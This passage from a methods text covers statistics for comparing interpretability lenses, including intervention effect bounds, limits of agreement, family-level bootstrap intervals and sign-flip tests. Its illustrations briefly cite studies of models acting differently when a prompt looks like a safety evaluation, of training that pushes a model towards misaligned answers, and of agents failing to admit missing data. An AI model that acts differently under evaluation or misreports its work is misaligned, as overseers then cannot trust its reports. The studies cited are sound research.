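At $c = 0.99$ the bound is $0.14\,a|g|$, which is small compared with $a|g|$, the largest effect that any push of this length could have. But lens A's actual effect may be much smaller than $a|g|$. A lens direction is an average over many prompts, while $g$ belongs to one prompt, and in a space of thousands of dimensions the two can easily be nearly perpendicular. If $v_A$ has a cosine of 0.05 with $g$, A's effect is $0.05\,a|g|$. B's effect could then be anything from about $-0.09\,a|g|$, which would make the target less likely, to $0.19\,a|g|$, nearly four times A's effect.

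The table gives the largest possible difference as a fraction of $a|g|$.

| Cosine between $v_A$ and $v_B$ | If $v_A$ points along $g$ | If $v_A$ is nearly perpendicular to $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

So a given cosine guarantees less about B's effect when lens A's effect is weak. In the example above, the cosine would have to be about 0.99999 to ensure that B's effect is within 10% of A's.

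These are worst cases. If the error in B's direction were random with respect to $g$, the typical difference at $c = 0.99$ in a model of width 2,560 would be about $0.003\,a|g|$, or 6% of A's effect in the example. The errors of a J-lens fitted with less computation are probably not random, because they come from the model's derivatives, which are largest for changes that the later layers amplify. The errors may therefore lie disproportionately in directions that affect the output. The true difference is presumably between this estimate and the worst case, and measuring it requires running the interventions.

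A low cosine between two directions does not show that their effects differ, either. Two directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with $g$ have equal first-order effects, but if their components perpendicular to $g$ are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two directions is only 0.09. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an earlier study that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that all induced the same behaviour.

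Nadaf's experiment used function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that demonstrate a task minus the average on prompts that do not, and adding it to a model's activations makes the model perform the task. For each of 12 tasks on six models, Nadaf extracted a vector from each of eight prompt templates and tested it on the other seven, for a total of 4,032 pairs. After accounting for which task a pair belonged to, the cosine between the two templates' vectors explained at most another 1.1% of the variation in accuracy. The study reports the best accuracy over a range of strengths and layers, and this search can compensate for a poorer direction, so the result probably understates how well cosine can predict effects at a fixed strength.

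Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similarly weak link between overlap and effect in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after writing out its reasoning. They then removed the shared features and measured how far the answer's probability fell. When the cosine between the two sets of feature activations was above the median, an above-median fall was only 8% more likely than the base rate. The cosine compares two states of a model, not two intervention directions, so this is only indirect evidence about lenses.

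A cosine between two lenses' directions should also be compared with a baseline, because directions within a single lens overlap. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B passages in various languages, along with a table that assigned a letter to each of four languages, and asked which letter matched the passage's language. The J-lens directions for the names of the 20 languages studied had an average cosine of 0.50 with each other, but their effects were specific. When Mazaheri replaced activations at layer 39 with those from a passage in another language, the model often gave the letter for the new language. Removing the new language's direction from the replacement lowered that rate by 11 to 19 percentage points, while removing a different language's direction changed it by less than 2 points on average. If two lenses' directions for "Spanish" had a cosine of 0.5,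 they would be no closer than the J-lens directions for two different languages typically are.

### Similar readouts with different effects

The same paper gives the clearest measurement of how much a lens's readout can differ from an effect on the output. For 80 pairs of passages, Mazaheri replaced one of three things at layer 39 with its value from the other passage: the whole residual stream, the output of the attention block (the part of a layer that moves information between token positions), or the output of a single attention head in that block. For each replacement, Mazaheri recorded how far the other passage's language rose in the J-lens's ranking of the vocabulary, and how far the model's preference moved towards that language's letter relative to the other wrong letters.

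Replacing the residual stream, the attention output and the head's output moved the ranking by 1.83, 1.68 and 1.63 powers of ten respectively, all within 12% of one another. The same replacements moved the preference by 2.56, 0.44 and 0.35, so the largest shift was about seven times the smallest. They switched the model's answer to the predicted letter in 29, 1 and 0 of the 80 pairs. Across individual trials, the correlations between the shift in the readout and the shift in the preference were 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08. Two of these were distinguishable from zero, so the readout carried some information about the effect, but very little about its size.

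The residual stream unsurprisingly had the largest effect, because it includes the attention block's output, but the readout barely reflected the difference. The choice of scale could have hidden the difference further. In a related experiment on 120 pairs, a percentile ranking gave almost identical shifts for the residual stream and the attention output, 0.0137 and 0.0135, while a logarithmic ranking separated them, at 1.91 and 1.62. The percentile barely changes near the top of a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, so two quite different ranks can have nearly the same percentile.

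Mazaheri compared components of a model under one lens, not two lenses. The comparison also used only one assignment of passages to pairs. Elsewhere in the paper, between 15 and 23 of 42 components reached significance depending on the assignment, so the exact ratio may differ under another one. But the result undermines one argument for substituting one lens for another, namely that two interventions that move a readout by the same amount must have about the same effect on the answer.

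A further argument in the paper rules out some comparisons of lens matrices. Multiply a model's activations after layer $\ell$ by a positive number $a_\ell$, which may differ from layer to layer, and adjust the network so that all its outputs stay the same. The Jacobian changes anyway:

$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_{\text{final}}}{a_\ell}\, J_\ell.$$

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the activations from layer 20 upwards. The average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 doubled, while no output score changed by more than 0.000014. The rescaled network needs a multiplier on the path that carries activations past each layer, and standard transformers don't have one there, but the argument holds as long as the two networks compute the same function. The size of $J_\ell$ is therefore partly arbitrary, and so is the raw distance between two lenses' matrices. Dividing that distance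 by the size of one matrix at the same layer removes only the arbitrary factor. Rescaling doesn't change the J-lens readout or the cosines between directions, but it does change the effect of a push with a fixed coefficient $\alpha$, which is another reason to set the push as a fraction of the activation's length.

### What the average difference leaves out

The average paired difference avoids these problems, since it is in nats and measures the effect directly. But differences in opposite directions cancel. If lens A's effect is 1 nat larger than lens B's on half of the items and 1 nat smaller on the other half, the average is zero, even though the target is 2.7 times as probable under one lens as under the other on every item. Correlation can also miss these differences. If A's effects have a standard deviation of 3 nats and the same distribution in both halves, the Pearson and concordance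 coefficients are both 0.95.

The cancellation matters to a researcher who edits single prompts, but lens B would serve as well as lens A for one who wants a concept's average effect over many prompts. In steering experiments, the average result can be good even when many individual results are not. Nadaf found that function vectors lowered a task's average accuracy in at most 1% of cases, and notes that this is compatible with other researchers' reports that many individual examples move the wrong way. The formal test in a later section applies to the average difference, so a researcher should also report some measures of the individual differences.

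The most common such measure in medicine is the limits of agreement. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review, found that 85% of the studies it covered used this approach. With $\bar d$ for the average paired difference and $s_d$ for the standard deviation, the limits are

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\, s_d,$$

and they enclose about 95% of the differences if these are roughly normal. For two lenses, limits of −0.3 and 0.4 nats mean that on most items the target is between 0.74 and 1.49 times as probable under A as under B. Bland and Altman give an example from blood-oxygen monitors, which differed by an average of 0.42 percentage points. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the limits of −2.0 and 2.8 were narrow enough for clinical use.

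The limits are also estimates, each with a standard error of about $\sqrt{3s_d^2/n}$ for $n$ independent items, which is 0.05 nats with 100 items and an $s_d$ of 0.3. For grouped data, Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020) warn in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data* that limits become too narrow when averaging has removed some of the variation between single readings. They fit a model with a separate variance for each source of variation, which for lenses means one between families and one within them, and add the variances. With standard deviations of 0.1 nats between families and 0.3 within, the limits for a single item are 0.62 nats either side of the average. Averaging ten items per family first would shrink this to 0.27 and hide most of the disagreement.

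Plotting each difference against the average of the two effects shows whether a single pair of limits of agreement is adequate. If B's effect is always 1.5 times A's, the points fall on a sloping line, and the limits are too wide for weak effects and too narrow for strong ones. Bland and Altman advise against plotting the differences against one method's values, because the two are related by construction. They recommend taking logarithms when the differences grow with the measurement, but a lens's effect can be negative, so reporting the slope is more practical here. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, such a plot showed that one rater scored low values too high and high values too low relative to another. This was not obvious from a scatterplot of the scores, which had a rank correlation of 0.94.

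The share of items outside a tolerance can be calculated without assuming that the differences are normally distributed. The researcher picks the largest acceptable difference for a single item and counts how many items exceed it. In the example where the differences are all +1 or −1 nat, every item falls outside a tolerance of 0.5 nats. Parker and colleagues recommend the coverage probability, which is the share of items within the tolerance, alongside a plot of the raw data. Small samples give limited assurance. If none of 100 independent items falls outside the tolerance, the true share could still be about 3%. Readers with a different tolerance may prefer the total deviation index, which is the smallest bound on the difference that contains a chosen share of items, such as 90%. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantitative Measurements from Automated Deep Segmentations* (2025) combined both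 measures with concordance, a Bland–Altman analysis and equivalence tests to assess measurements from medical scans that a neural network had segmented.

Averaging the differences within each family of items can show where the lenses disagree. If A is stronger on prompts about countries and B on prompts about food, the family averages will be about +1 and −1, and the researcher can restrict the claim of equivalence or look for the cause. If the signs are mixed within each family, the family averages will also be close to zero, and the disagreement will show up only in the item-level measures. Averages for small families are noisy. With five items and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the standard error is 0.13, so if there are many families, a few will look discrepant by chance.

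Finally, Bland and Altman observe that a method's repeatability limits how well any other method can agree with it. Repeating a forward pass gives nearly the same result, but fitting lens A on a different sample of prompts gives a slightly different lens. If there is enough compute, a useful reference is to fit lens A twice on separate samples and compare the two fits on the test items. If their limits of agreement are 0.3 nats either side of zero, a substitute required to stay within 0.1 nats on nearly every item would have to reproduce chance features of one particular fit.

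## Resampling whole families of prompts

The earlier formula for the standard error of the average paired difference $\bar d$ assumed independent items, but items in these experiments are rarely independent. For example, a researcher might write twenty paraphrases of one question and push the model towards "Texas" in all of them. Every paraphrase uses the same two lens directions, so if an error in lens B's direction for "Texas" lowers lens B's result by 0.2 nats on one phrasing, it will probably lower it by about as much on the others. The twenty results mostly measure the same error, and they give little information about errors in the directions for other words.

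A simple model splits each difference into an overall average, a part common to the family and a remainder:

$$d_{fi} = \mu + a_f + \varepsilon_{fi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two items in the same family. With $F$ families of $m$ items each, and $\sigma^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\sigma^2}{Fm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

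The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance. For $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$ it is 6.7, so the correct standard error is about 2.6 times the naive one, and twenty paraphrases give as much information as about three independent items. Doubling the number of families halves the variance, but writing more paraphrases per family hardly helps, because a family can never give more information than $1/\rho$ independent items, or 3.3 in this case.

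The $\rho$ in this formula is the correlation between paired differences within a family. It can be much lower than the correlation between the effects themselves, because pairing removes the difficulty common to both lenses. In the previous section's example, with standard deviations of 0.1 nats between families and 0.3 within them, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the design effect for families of twenty is 2.9.

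### Choosing the families

A family should contain all the items whose differences between the lenses are likely to have correlated errors. If groups are nested, such as paraphrases within templates within concepts, the family should be the outermost group, because it includes the correlation at every level below. When comparing two lenses, grouping items by target word is a natural choice, because an error in a word's direction affects every item where the researcher uses that direction.

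Templates can also matter, because they determine where the push is applied and which other answers compete with the target. If each of 20 words appears in each of 10 templates, grouping by word misses the correlation between prompts that share a template, and grouping by template misses the correlation between prompts that share a word. The researcher can instead draw words and templates separately, and weight each prompt by the number of times its word was drawn multiplied by the number of times its template was drawn. This tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports an interval computed in a similar way, crossing templates with pairs of names. Its prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", combine a few sentence templates with many names.

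Another approach is to repeat the analysis with different groupings. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing one safety-relevant fact alters a model's judgements and actions, using 300 matched pairs of scenarios. The main intervals came from resampling pairs. As checks, the researchers resampled 43 families of templates, resampled 51 groups that also separated the templates by context, and left out each template family in turn. The conclusion that the models differed held in every check. If the groupings disagree in a lens comparison, the wider interval is safer. The researcher should choose the main grouping before seeing the differences, because narrow groupings usually give narrower intervals and so make equivalence easier to claim.

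### The family bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by treating the sample as a stand-in for the population and drawing new samples from it. In the version for families, each draw takes a whole family of prompts rather than a single prompt.

1. Compute $d$ for every item and sort the items into their $F$ families.
2. Draw $F$ families at random with replacement, so that some come up more than once and others not at all.
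3. Keep every item in each drawn family, with both lenses' results together, and count a family twice if it came up twice.
4. Compute the average difference in this new sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and take the 5th and 95th percentiles of the averages.

The result is a 90% interval, which a later section uses to judge equivalence. The procedure does not rerun the model, so 10,000 repetitions take little time. With that many, the random error in each endpoint is about 2% of the standard error, compared with about 7% for 1,000 repetitions.

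In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used this procedure to test whether language models protect users from rental scams. They wrote 20 housing scenarios in 15 versions each and resampled whole scenarios, keeping all 15 versions together. The correlation within scenarios differed between models on the same prompts. Llama 3.1 8B intervened in 24.2% of the 240 scam cases, with a 95% interval from 13.3% to 37.1%. This interval is 2.2 times as wide as the usual formula for independent cases gives, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.35. GPT-4.1-mini intervened in 50.0%, and its interval, from 44.6% to 55.4%, is about 15% narrower than the formula gives.

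Grouping can narrow an interval when every family contains the same mixture of conditions. Each scenario had the same four types of scam, and if GPT-4.1-mini's behaviour depended mainly on the type, the scenarios would differ less from one another than random sets of cases. A lens experiment that uses every template in every family could also get a narrower interval. A researcher therefore cannot take $\rho$ from another study, even one with the same prompts, and has to estimate it from the differences.

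### How much wider the intervals become

In *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged research proposals that four other models had written in response to 200 sets of papers. The six pairs of proposals for each set came from the same papers and the same four proposals. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27%. The intervals are for Bradley–Terry abilities, which are scores fitted to wins and losses, so the design effect applies only roughly. It would put $\rho$ between about 0.05 and 0.12. With the same correlations, resampling whole families of twenty would widen the intervals by about 40 to 80%.

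Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger figure in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, a study of how language models reply to one another. Their intervals became roughly 1.5 times as wide when they resampled pairings of models. However, this analysis had only five pairings, and they also resampled the conversations within each pairing they drew.

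This extra step counts some of the noise twice. A family's average already contains the noise of its items, so resampling whole families accounts for it, and resampling inside them adds it again. Even if the items were completely independent, the extra step would multiply the variance by about $2 - 1/F$, which makes the interval 1.34 times as wide for five families. Much of the reported widening could therefore come from the procedure. The distortion is small when families differ (about 5% of the standard error for $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$), but keeping families whole avoids it.

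Dahiya and Blondin also resample at both levels, first templates and then the items within them. In an experiment with six to eight templates, the resulting intervals were 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide as those from resampling items alone. Resampling at both levels counts item-level noise twice, but this could widen the intervals by a factor of at most about 1.4, so the effect of their intervention must have differed substantially between templates.

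### Weighting families or items

If families differ in size, there are two averages to choose from:

$$\bar d_{\text{item}} = \frac{\sum_f m_f\,\bar d_f}{\sum_f m_f}, \qquad \bar d_{\text{family}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_f \bar d_f,$$

where $m_f$ is the number of items in family $f$ and $\bar d_f$ is their average difference. Suppose that one family has 40 items with an average difference of 0.20 nats, and four others have 5 items each with an average of zero. Weighting items equally gives 0.13 nats and weighting families equally gives 0.04. Both are correct, but they estimate different quantities. The item-weighted average describes a collection of prompts with the same proportions as the test set, and the family-weighted average describes a typical family.

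Item weights make sense when family sizes reflect how often the researcher will use each kind of prompt. More often, the sizes reflect how easy it was to generate variants of a template, in which case equal family weights are better. Item weighting also lets a large family dominate the uncertainty. In the example, the effective number of families is only about 2.1 out of five, using the formula $(\sum m_f)^2/\sum m_f^2$, where $m_f$ is the number of prompts in family $f$.

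The bootstrap must use the same weighting as the estimate. When each item has equal weight, the denominator is the number of items, which changes between resamples if families differ in size. The researcher therefore has to recompute it for each resample, as Xu and colleagues do for a rate that depends on how often a model intervened. If all families are the same size, the item-weighted and family-weighted averages are equal, so the researcher doesn't have to choose between them.

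### Percentile, BCa and studentised intervals

The interval described above is the percentile interval. It is easy to explain and works well if there are many families and their averages are distributed roughly symmetrically. If a few families have very large differences, the distribution is skewed, and the interval tends to miss the true value more often on one side.

The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) reduces this problem by reading off different percentiles. In place of the 5th percentile, it uses the percentile

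$$\Phi\!\left(z_0 + \frac{z_0 - 1.645}{1 - a\,(z_0 - 1.645)}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the upper limit has $+1.645$ in place of $-1.645$. The number $z_0$ depends on the share of resampled averages that fall below the observed one, and is zero if the share is half. The number $a$ measures skewness, and the researcher computes it by leaving out one family at a time. If $z_0 = 0$ and $a = 0.05$, the interval runs from about the 6th to the 96th percentile. Standard software often leaves out single items when it computes $a$, which would be wrong here.

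The studentised interval also estimates a standard error $s^*$ in every resample, from the spread of the drawn families' averages, and computes $t^* = (\bar d^* - \bar d)/s^*$. With $q_{05}$ and $q_{95}$ as the 5th and 95th percentiles of $t^*$ and $s$ as the standard error in the original data, the interval is

$$[\,\bar d - q_{95}\,s,\;\; \bar d - q_{05}\,s\,].$$

With few families, $s^*$ varies a lot and $t^*$ takes more extreme values, so the interval widens, as it should. BCa has no comparable adjustment.

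The studentised method becomes unstable when a few families contain most of the effect. This happened in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), which tested whether models respond differently when a prompt looks like a safety evaluation, using 20 items with 42 responses to each. For refusals, resampling whole items and studentising gave a p-value of 0.062, close to the 0.050 from the standard large-sample formula. For harmful responses, the p-value rose to 0.18, although 99.5% of the resamples had an effect in the same direction. Burnat and Davidson attribute this to unreliable standard errors for rare events. One item had produced 29 of one model's 48 harmful responses, so a resample without that item would look very different. In a lens comparison, a plot of the family averages will show whether a few families contain most of the effect.

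### When there are few families

A percentile interval from few families is too narrow for two reasons. The bootstrap estimates the variance of the family averages with a divisor of $F$ instead of the $F - 1$ that would make the estimate unbiased. It also doesn't account for the uncertainty in that estimate, as Student's $t$ distribution does. The table shows the combined effect when all families have equal weight and their averages are normally distributed.

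| Families | Approximate coverage of a nominal 90% percentile interval | Width of the $t$ interval relative to the percentile interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 1.45 |
| 10 | 85% | 1.17 |
| 20 | 87% | 1.08 |
| 40 | 89% | 1.04 |

With three families, the percentile interval is almost meaningless. Only ten distinct resamples are possible, and no resampled average can lie outside the range of the three family averages. If all three averages are positive or all three are negative, the interval always excludes zero. When the true difference is zero and each average is equally likely to have either sign, this happens a quarter of the time, though the intended rate is at most 10%. In an equivalence test, an interval this narrow can fit inside the margin too easily.

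Dahiya and Blondin faced this problem in their main experiment, where they replaced the outputs of selected attention heads. They had three groups of templates for most models and four for another. On their stricter measure, the intervals for all four models were above zero when they resampled only items, but two included zero when they resampled templates as well. They report both kinds of interval because a handful of templates gives a poor estimate of how templates vary. Resampling items supports claims about new names in the same templates, while resampling templates as well is an attempt to support claims about new templates from only three or four.

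The simplest correction is to treat the $F$ family averages as $F$ observations and use the $t$ distribution with $F - 1$ degrees of freedom:

$$\bar d_{\text{family}} \pm t_{F-1}\,\frac{s_F}{\sqrt F},$$

where $s_F$ is the standard deviation of the family averages. Take five invented averages of −0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.13 nats. The percentile interval runs from about 0.015 to 0.086 and the $t$ interval from −0.002 to 0.102, so only the first excludes zero. The $t$ interval relies on roughly normal family averages, which nobody can check with five of them.

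A better remedy is to design the experiment with more families and fewer items in each. If $\rho$ is 0.3, 200 items in 40 families of five have a design effect of 2.2, compared with 6.7 for ten families of twenty. The standard error falls by 43% for the same number of model runs. A researcher who can't write new families can limit the claim to the templates tested and report the average for each.

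### Refitting the lens

Even with many families, the interval covers only variation among prompts like those sampled, so results on other prompts can differ by more than it indicates. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activations at the second mention of a name, which lowered the correct name's lead by 4.12 logits on template prompts. On 34 hand-written prompts with varied syntax, the lead fell by 2.15 logits, with an interval from 1.39 to 2.91.

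The interval also leaves out variation between models. Early in the same model's training, changing the repeated name in the prompt raised the correct name's lead by 0.83 logits, with an interval from 0.68 to 1.02. Dahiya and Blondin made the same change in nine other training runs, which differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. The effects ranged from 0.58 to 1.51 logits, and only two of the nine fell inside the first run's interval. Different sets of prompts may explain some of the spread, but the size of the effect clearly depends on the training run too.

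Results also vary with the sample of text used to fit each lens. Whether the interval should include this variation depends on the claim. A researcher using one particular lens file can treat it as fixed. But the claim that J-lenses fitted on 25 prompts can replace those fitted on 1,000 is about a method, and a single fit of each cannot support it, however many prompts the researcher tests them on.

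To include the variation from fitting the lenses, the researcher fits lens A $K_A$ times and lens B $K_B$ times, each on a separate sample of text, and runs every fit on every item. Each bootstrap repetition draws $F$ families as before, plus $K_A$ fits of lens A and $K_B$ fits of lens B, all with replacement. The researcher then averages each lens's effects over the drawn fits and items, and subtracts one average from the other. If each fit of B uses part of the text for a particular fit of A, the two fits should be drawn as a pair. A logit lens is not fitted to text, so it has no fits to resample.

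With independent fits, the variance of the average difference is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx s^2 + \frac{\tau_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\tau_B^2}{K_B},$$

where $s$ is the standard error from the families and $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the standard deviations of each lens's average effect from one fit to another. More prompts reduce only the first term. Suppose that $s$ is 0.02 nats, $\tau_B$ is 0.05 and lens A is fixed. With one fit of B the true standard error is 0.054, though the family bootstrap would report 0.02. Five fits bring it down to 0.03.

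Resampling only five fits also understates their contribution to the standard error by about 11%, for the same reason as with families. Repeated fitting is practical for the lens that takes less computation, since five fits of a 25-prompt J-lens together take an eighth of the computation of one 1,000-prompt lens. Refitting the 1,000-prompt lens takes much more computation, but its fits probably vary less because each averages over more text. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average over fits, and a user will normally have only one fit, so the researcher should also report each fit's average difference.

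## The sign-flip test for a difference

The family bootstrap gives a range of plausible values for the average difference between two lenses. A researcher can also use a sign-flip test to check whether that difference is distinguishable from zero. The test doesn't require normally distributed family averages. Reversing the sign of a family's average difference is the same as swapping the labels "lens A" and "lens B" in that family. If the labels are irrelevant, the swapped data were as likely to occur as the real data. The researcher can therefore compare the observed average with the averages from all possible swaps.

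### The procedure

1. Average the paired differences within each of the $F$ families to get $\bar d_1, \dots, \bar d_F$, then average these to get $\bar d$.
2. Give each family a sign $s_f$ of +1 or −1, multiply its average by that sign, and average the results.
3. Repeat step 2 for all $2^F$ sets of signs, including the set that leaves every family as it was.
4. Count the sets whose average is at least as far from zero as $\bar d$, and divide by $2^F$.

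The result is the two-sided p-value:

$$p = \frac{1}{2^F}\,\#\left\{s : \left|\frac{1}{F}\sum_f s_f\,\bar d_f\right| \ge |\bar d|\right\}.$$

The five invented family averages from the previous section are −0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.13 nats, with an overall average of 0.05. Of the 32 possible sets of signs, only the one that makes all five positive gives a higher average, 0.058. That set, the observed one, and the same two with every sign reversed are the only four whose averages are at least 0.05 from zero, so $p$ is 4/32, or 0.125. A t-test on the same numbers gives a $p$ of about 0.11.

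Fisher introduced the test in 1935, using Charles Darwin's measurements of maize plants. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, works through six of Darwin's pairs, each with one cross-fertilised and one self-fertilised plant. The cross-fertilised plant was taller in five pairs, but in the other pair it was more than eight inches shorter. Of the 64 possible ways to assign signs to the six height differences, 44 gave a total at least as far from zero as the observed total, so $p$ was 0.69.

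### Random sampling and the plus-one correction

Twenty families have about a million sets of signs, which a computer can go through quickly, but forty have about a trillion. With that many, the researcher draws $m$ random sets instead, with a fair coin flip for each family. If $b$ of them give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}.$$

The added ones count the observed data as one of the sets. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why $b/m$ is too small. If the labels are irrelevant and there are no ties, the observed average is equally likely to have any rank among the $m+1$ averages, so $b$ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $m$. The chance that $b/m$ is at most $\alpha$ is then

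$$\frac{\lfloor m\alpha \rfloor + 1}{m+1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the false positive rate is 9.5% with 20 random sets and 5.1% with 1,000. The excess hardly matters for a single test, but $b/m$ can also be exactly zero, which is a problem when a researcher tests many layers or words. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each would produce about 30 p-values of zero even if no gene had an effect, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

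With the correction, the false-positive rate stays at or below $\alpha$ for any number of random sets of signs, as *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) states for its own sign-flip test. More sets make the p-value less noisy, and with 9,999 sets, a p-value near 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002. The signs have to be random. Hemerik warns that using a selected subset of the possible rearrangements can make this kind of test far too strict or too lenient.

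### What the test assumes

If the null hypothesis is true, the joint distribution of the family averages must stay the same when any of their signs are reversed:

$$(\bar d_1, \dots, \bar d_F) \;\overset{d}{=}\; (s_1 \bar d_1, \dots, s_F \bar d_F) \quad \text{for every set of signs } s.$$

Under the null hypothesis, given the sizes of the family averages, all $2^F$ sets of signs are equally likely, and the collection of averages used for comparison is the same whichever set occurred. At most 5% of the sets can have a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the chance of observing one of them is at most 5%. This holds for any number of families and doesn't require equal variances, which is useful because an average of five items is noisier than an average of forty.

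The assumption holds if the two lenses are exchangeable within each family, meaning that swapping their labels in any subset of the families leaves the joint distribution unchanged. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (Majhi, 2026) states this condition for batches of inputs run through two versions of a network, and notes that the batches need not be independent.

Two lenses fitted by the same method can fail this condition. Suppose the same code fits two J-lenses on separate samples of equally many prompts. Swapping the two lenses everywhere leaves the distribution unchanged, but that only justifies reversing all the signs together, which doesn't alter the absolute average. Reversing the signs one family at a time requires the fitting errors to be unrelated between families. If one sample of text happened to make all of lens B's directions slightly weaker, most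 families would favour lens A. The test could then correctly detect a difference between these two lens files, even though the fitting method is the same.

A lens fitted on 25 prompts is generally not exchangeable with one fitted on 1,000, because its errors are larger. The sign-flip test's assumption can still hold, because for independent families it only requires each family's average difference to be distributed symmetrically around zero.

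The sign-flip test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the differences are distributed symmetrically around zero. In a small experiment, a mean of zero is not enough. Suppose that lens A is stronger by 0.1 nats in 90% of families and weaker by 0.9 nats in the other 10%. The true average difference is zero, but a sample of ten families has a 35% chance of containing none in which lens A is weaker. All ten differences are then positive, and $p$ is 0.002. The test would therefore find a significant difference in about 35% of such experiments instead of 5%. With 40 families, the rate falls to about 9%. Hemerik, Goeman and Finos (2019), in *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions*, prove that under mild conditions the error rate approaches the intended level as the number of independent observations grows, even if they are very skewed.

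### The smallest possible p-value

Reversing every sign in a set doesn't change the absolute value of its average. The observed set and its reverse therefore always count as at least as extreme as the observed result, so the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than $2/2^F$.

| Families | Smallest two-sided p-value | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
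| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With five families, a two-sided test can't give a p-value below 0.05, however large the differences are. With six, it can, but only if the difference has the same sign in all six, because the next possible p-value is 4/64, or 0.063. Testing several layers requires more families. If a researcher tests ten layers and divides the threshold by ten, each layer needs at least nine.

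Families with a difference of exactly zero don't lower this limit, because flipping the sign of zero changes nothing. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) compared two instructions for getting an AI agent to admit that a query had never returned its data. The scores differed in only four of the 100 test cases. All four favoured the same instruction, so $p$ was $2/2^4$, or 0.125. In another comparison, 24 cases differed, all in the same direction, and $p$ was about one in eight million. Exact zeros are rare with log-probabilities but common with success rates, which is another reason to prefer log-probability as the main outcome.

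### Why the signs belong to families

Flipping the sign of each item separately is wrong when items in a family are dependent, because it makes the p-value far too small. Suppose lens A is stronger by 0.1 nats on all 60 items in three families of twenty paraphrases. Flipping items gives a p-value of $2/2^{60}$, while flipping families gives 2/8, or 0.25. The data may contain only three independent errors, one in each word's direction, and three errors can easily have the same sign by chance.

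Flipping each item's sign separately breaks up the correlation within families, so the averages used for comparison vary too little. In the previous section's example, with families of twenty and a correlation of 0.3, the observed average varies about 2.6 times as much as the item-level flips imply. A test at the 5% level would then find a difference in about 45% of experiments where none existed. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the false positive rate would be about 25%. Flipping whole families preserves the correlation, because all the items in a family change sign together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) follows the same principle by treating each cluster of prompts, rather than each generated response, as the unit of analysis.

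If items have equal weight, the researcher multiplies each family's average by its share of the items before flipping. For tests that flip whole clusters, *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives the condition that $\sum m_f^2/(\sum m_f)^2$ approaches zero as clusters are added. This ratio is one divided by the effective number of families from the previous section.

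The test is harder to apply when words are crossed with templates. *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) covers data with two overlapping groupings by giving every row and every column a sign and multiplying each entry by the signs of its row and column. This requires symmetry in both groupings. An error in a word's direction that shifted the result the same way in every template would violate that requirement, because the template signs would give the shared error different signs in different templates.

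### Interpreting the p-value

A large p-value does not show that two lenses have the same effect, and with few families even a large difference can fail to reach significance. If lens A is stronger by one nat in each of five families, the two-sided p-value is 0.063. For the comparison with four differing cases, Rocchia claims neither an effect nor its absence, partly because the study's protocol did not include an equivalence test.

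The same caution applies to deliberately strict rules. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) allows a claim of improvement only if a BCa interval lies above zero and a sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. This sensibly guards against false claims of improvement, but if researchers treated failing the rule as evidence of equivalence, its strictness would make equivalence easier to claim.

A small difference can still have a small p-value. Nadaf compared the first step of training on insecure code with the first step on the same code presented as educational, and measured how strongly each pushed a model towards misaligned answers. Across 75 clusters of prompts, the p-value was as small as 10,000 random rearrangements could give, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two conditions shared. Pairing the two conditions by cluster made the difference detectable, because their pushes had a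 correlation of 0.99 across clusters.

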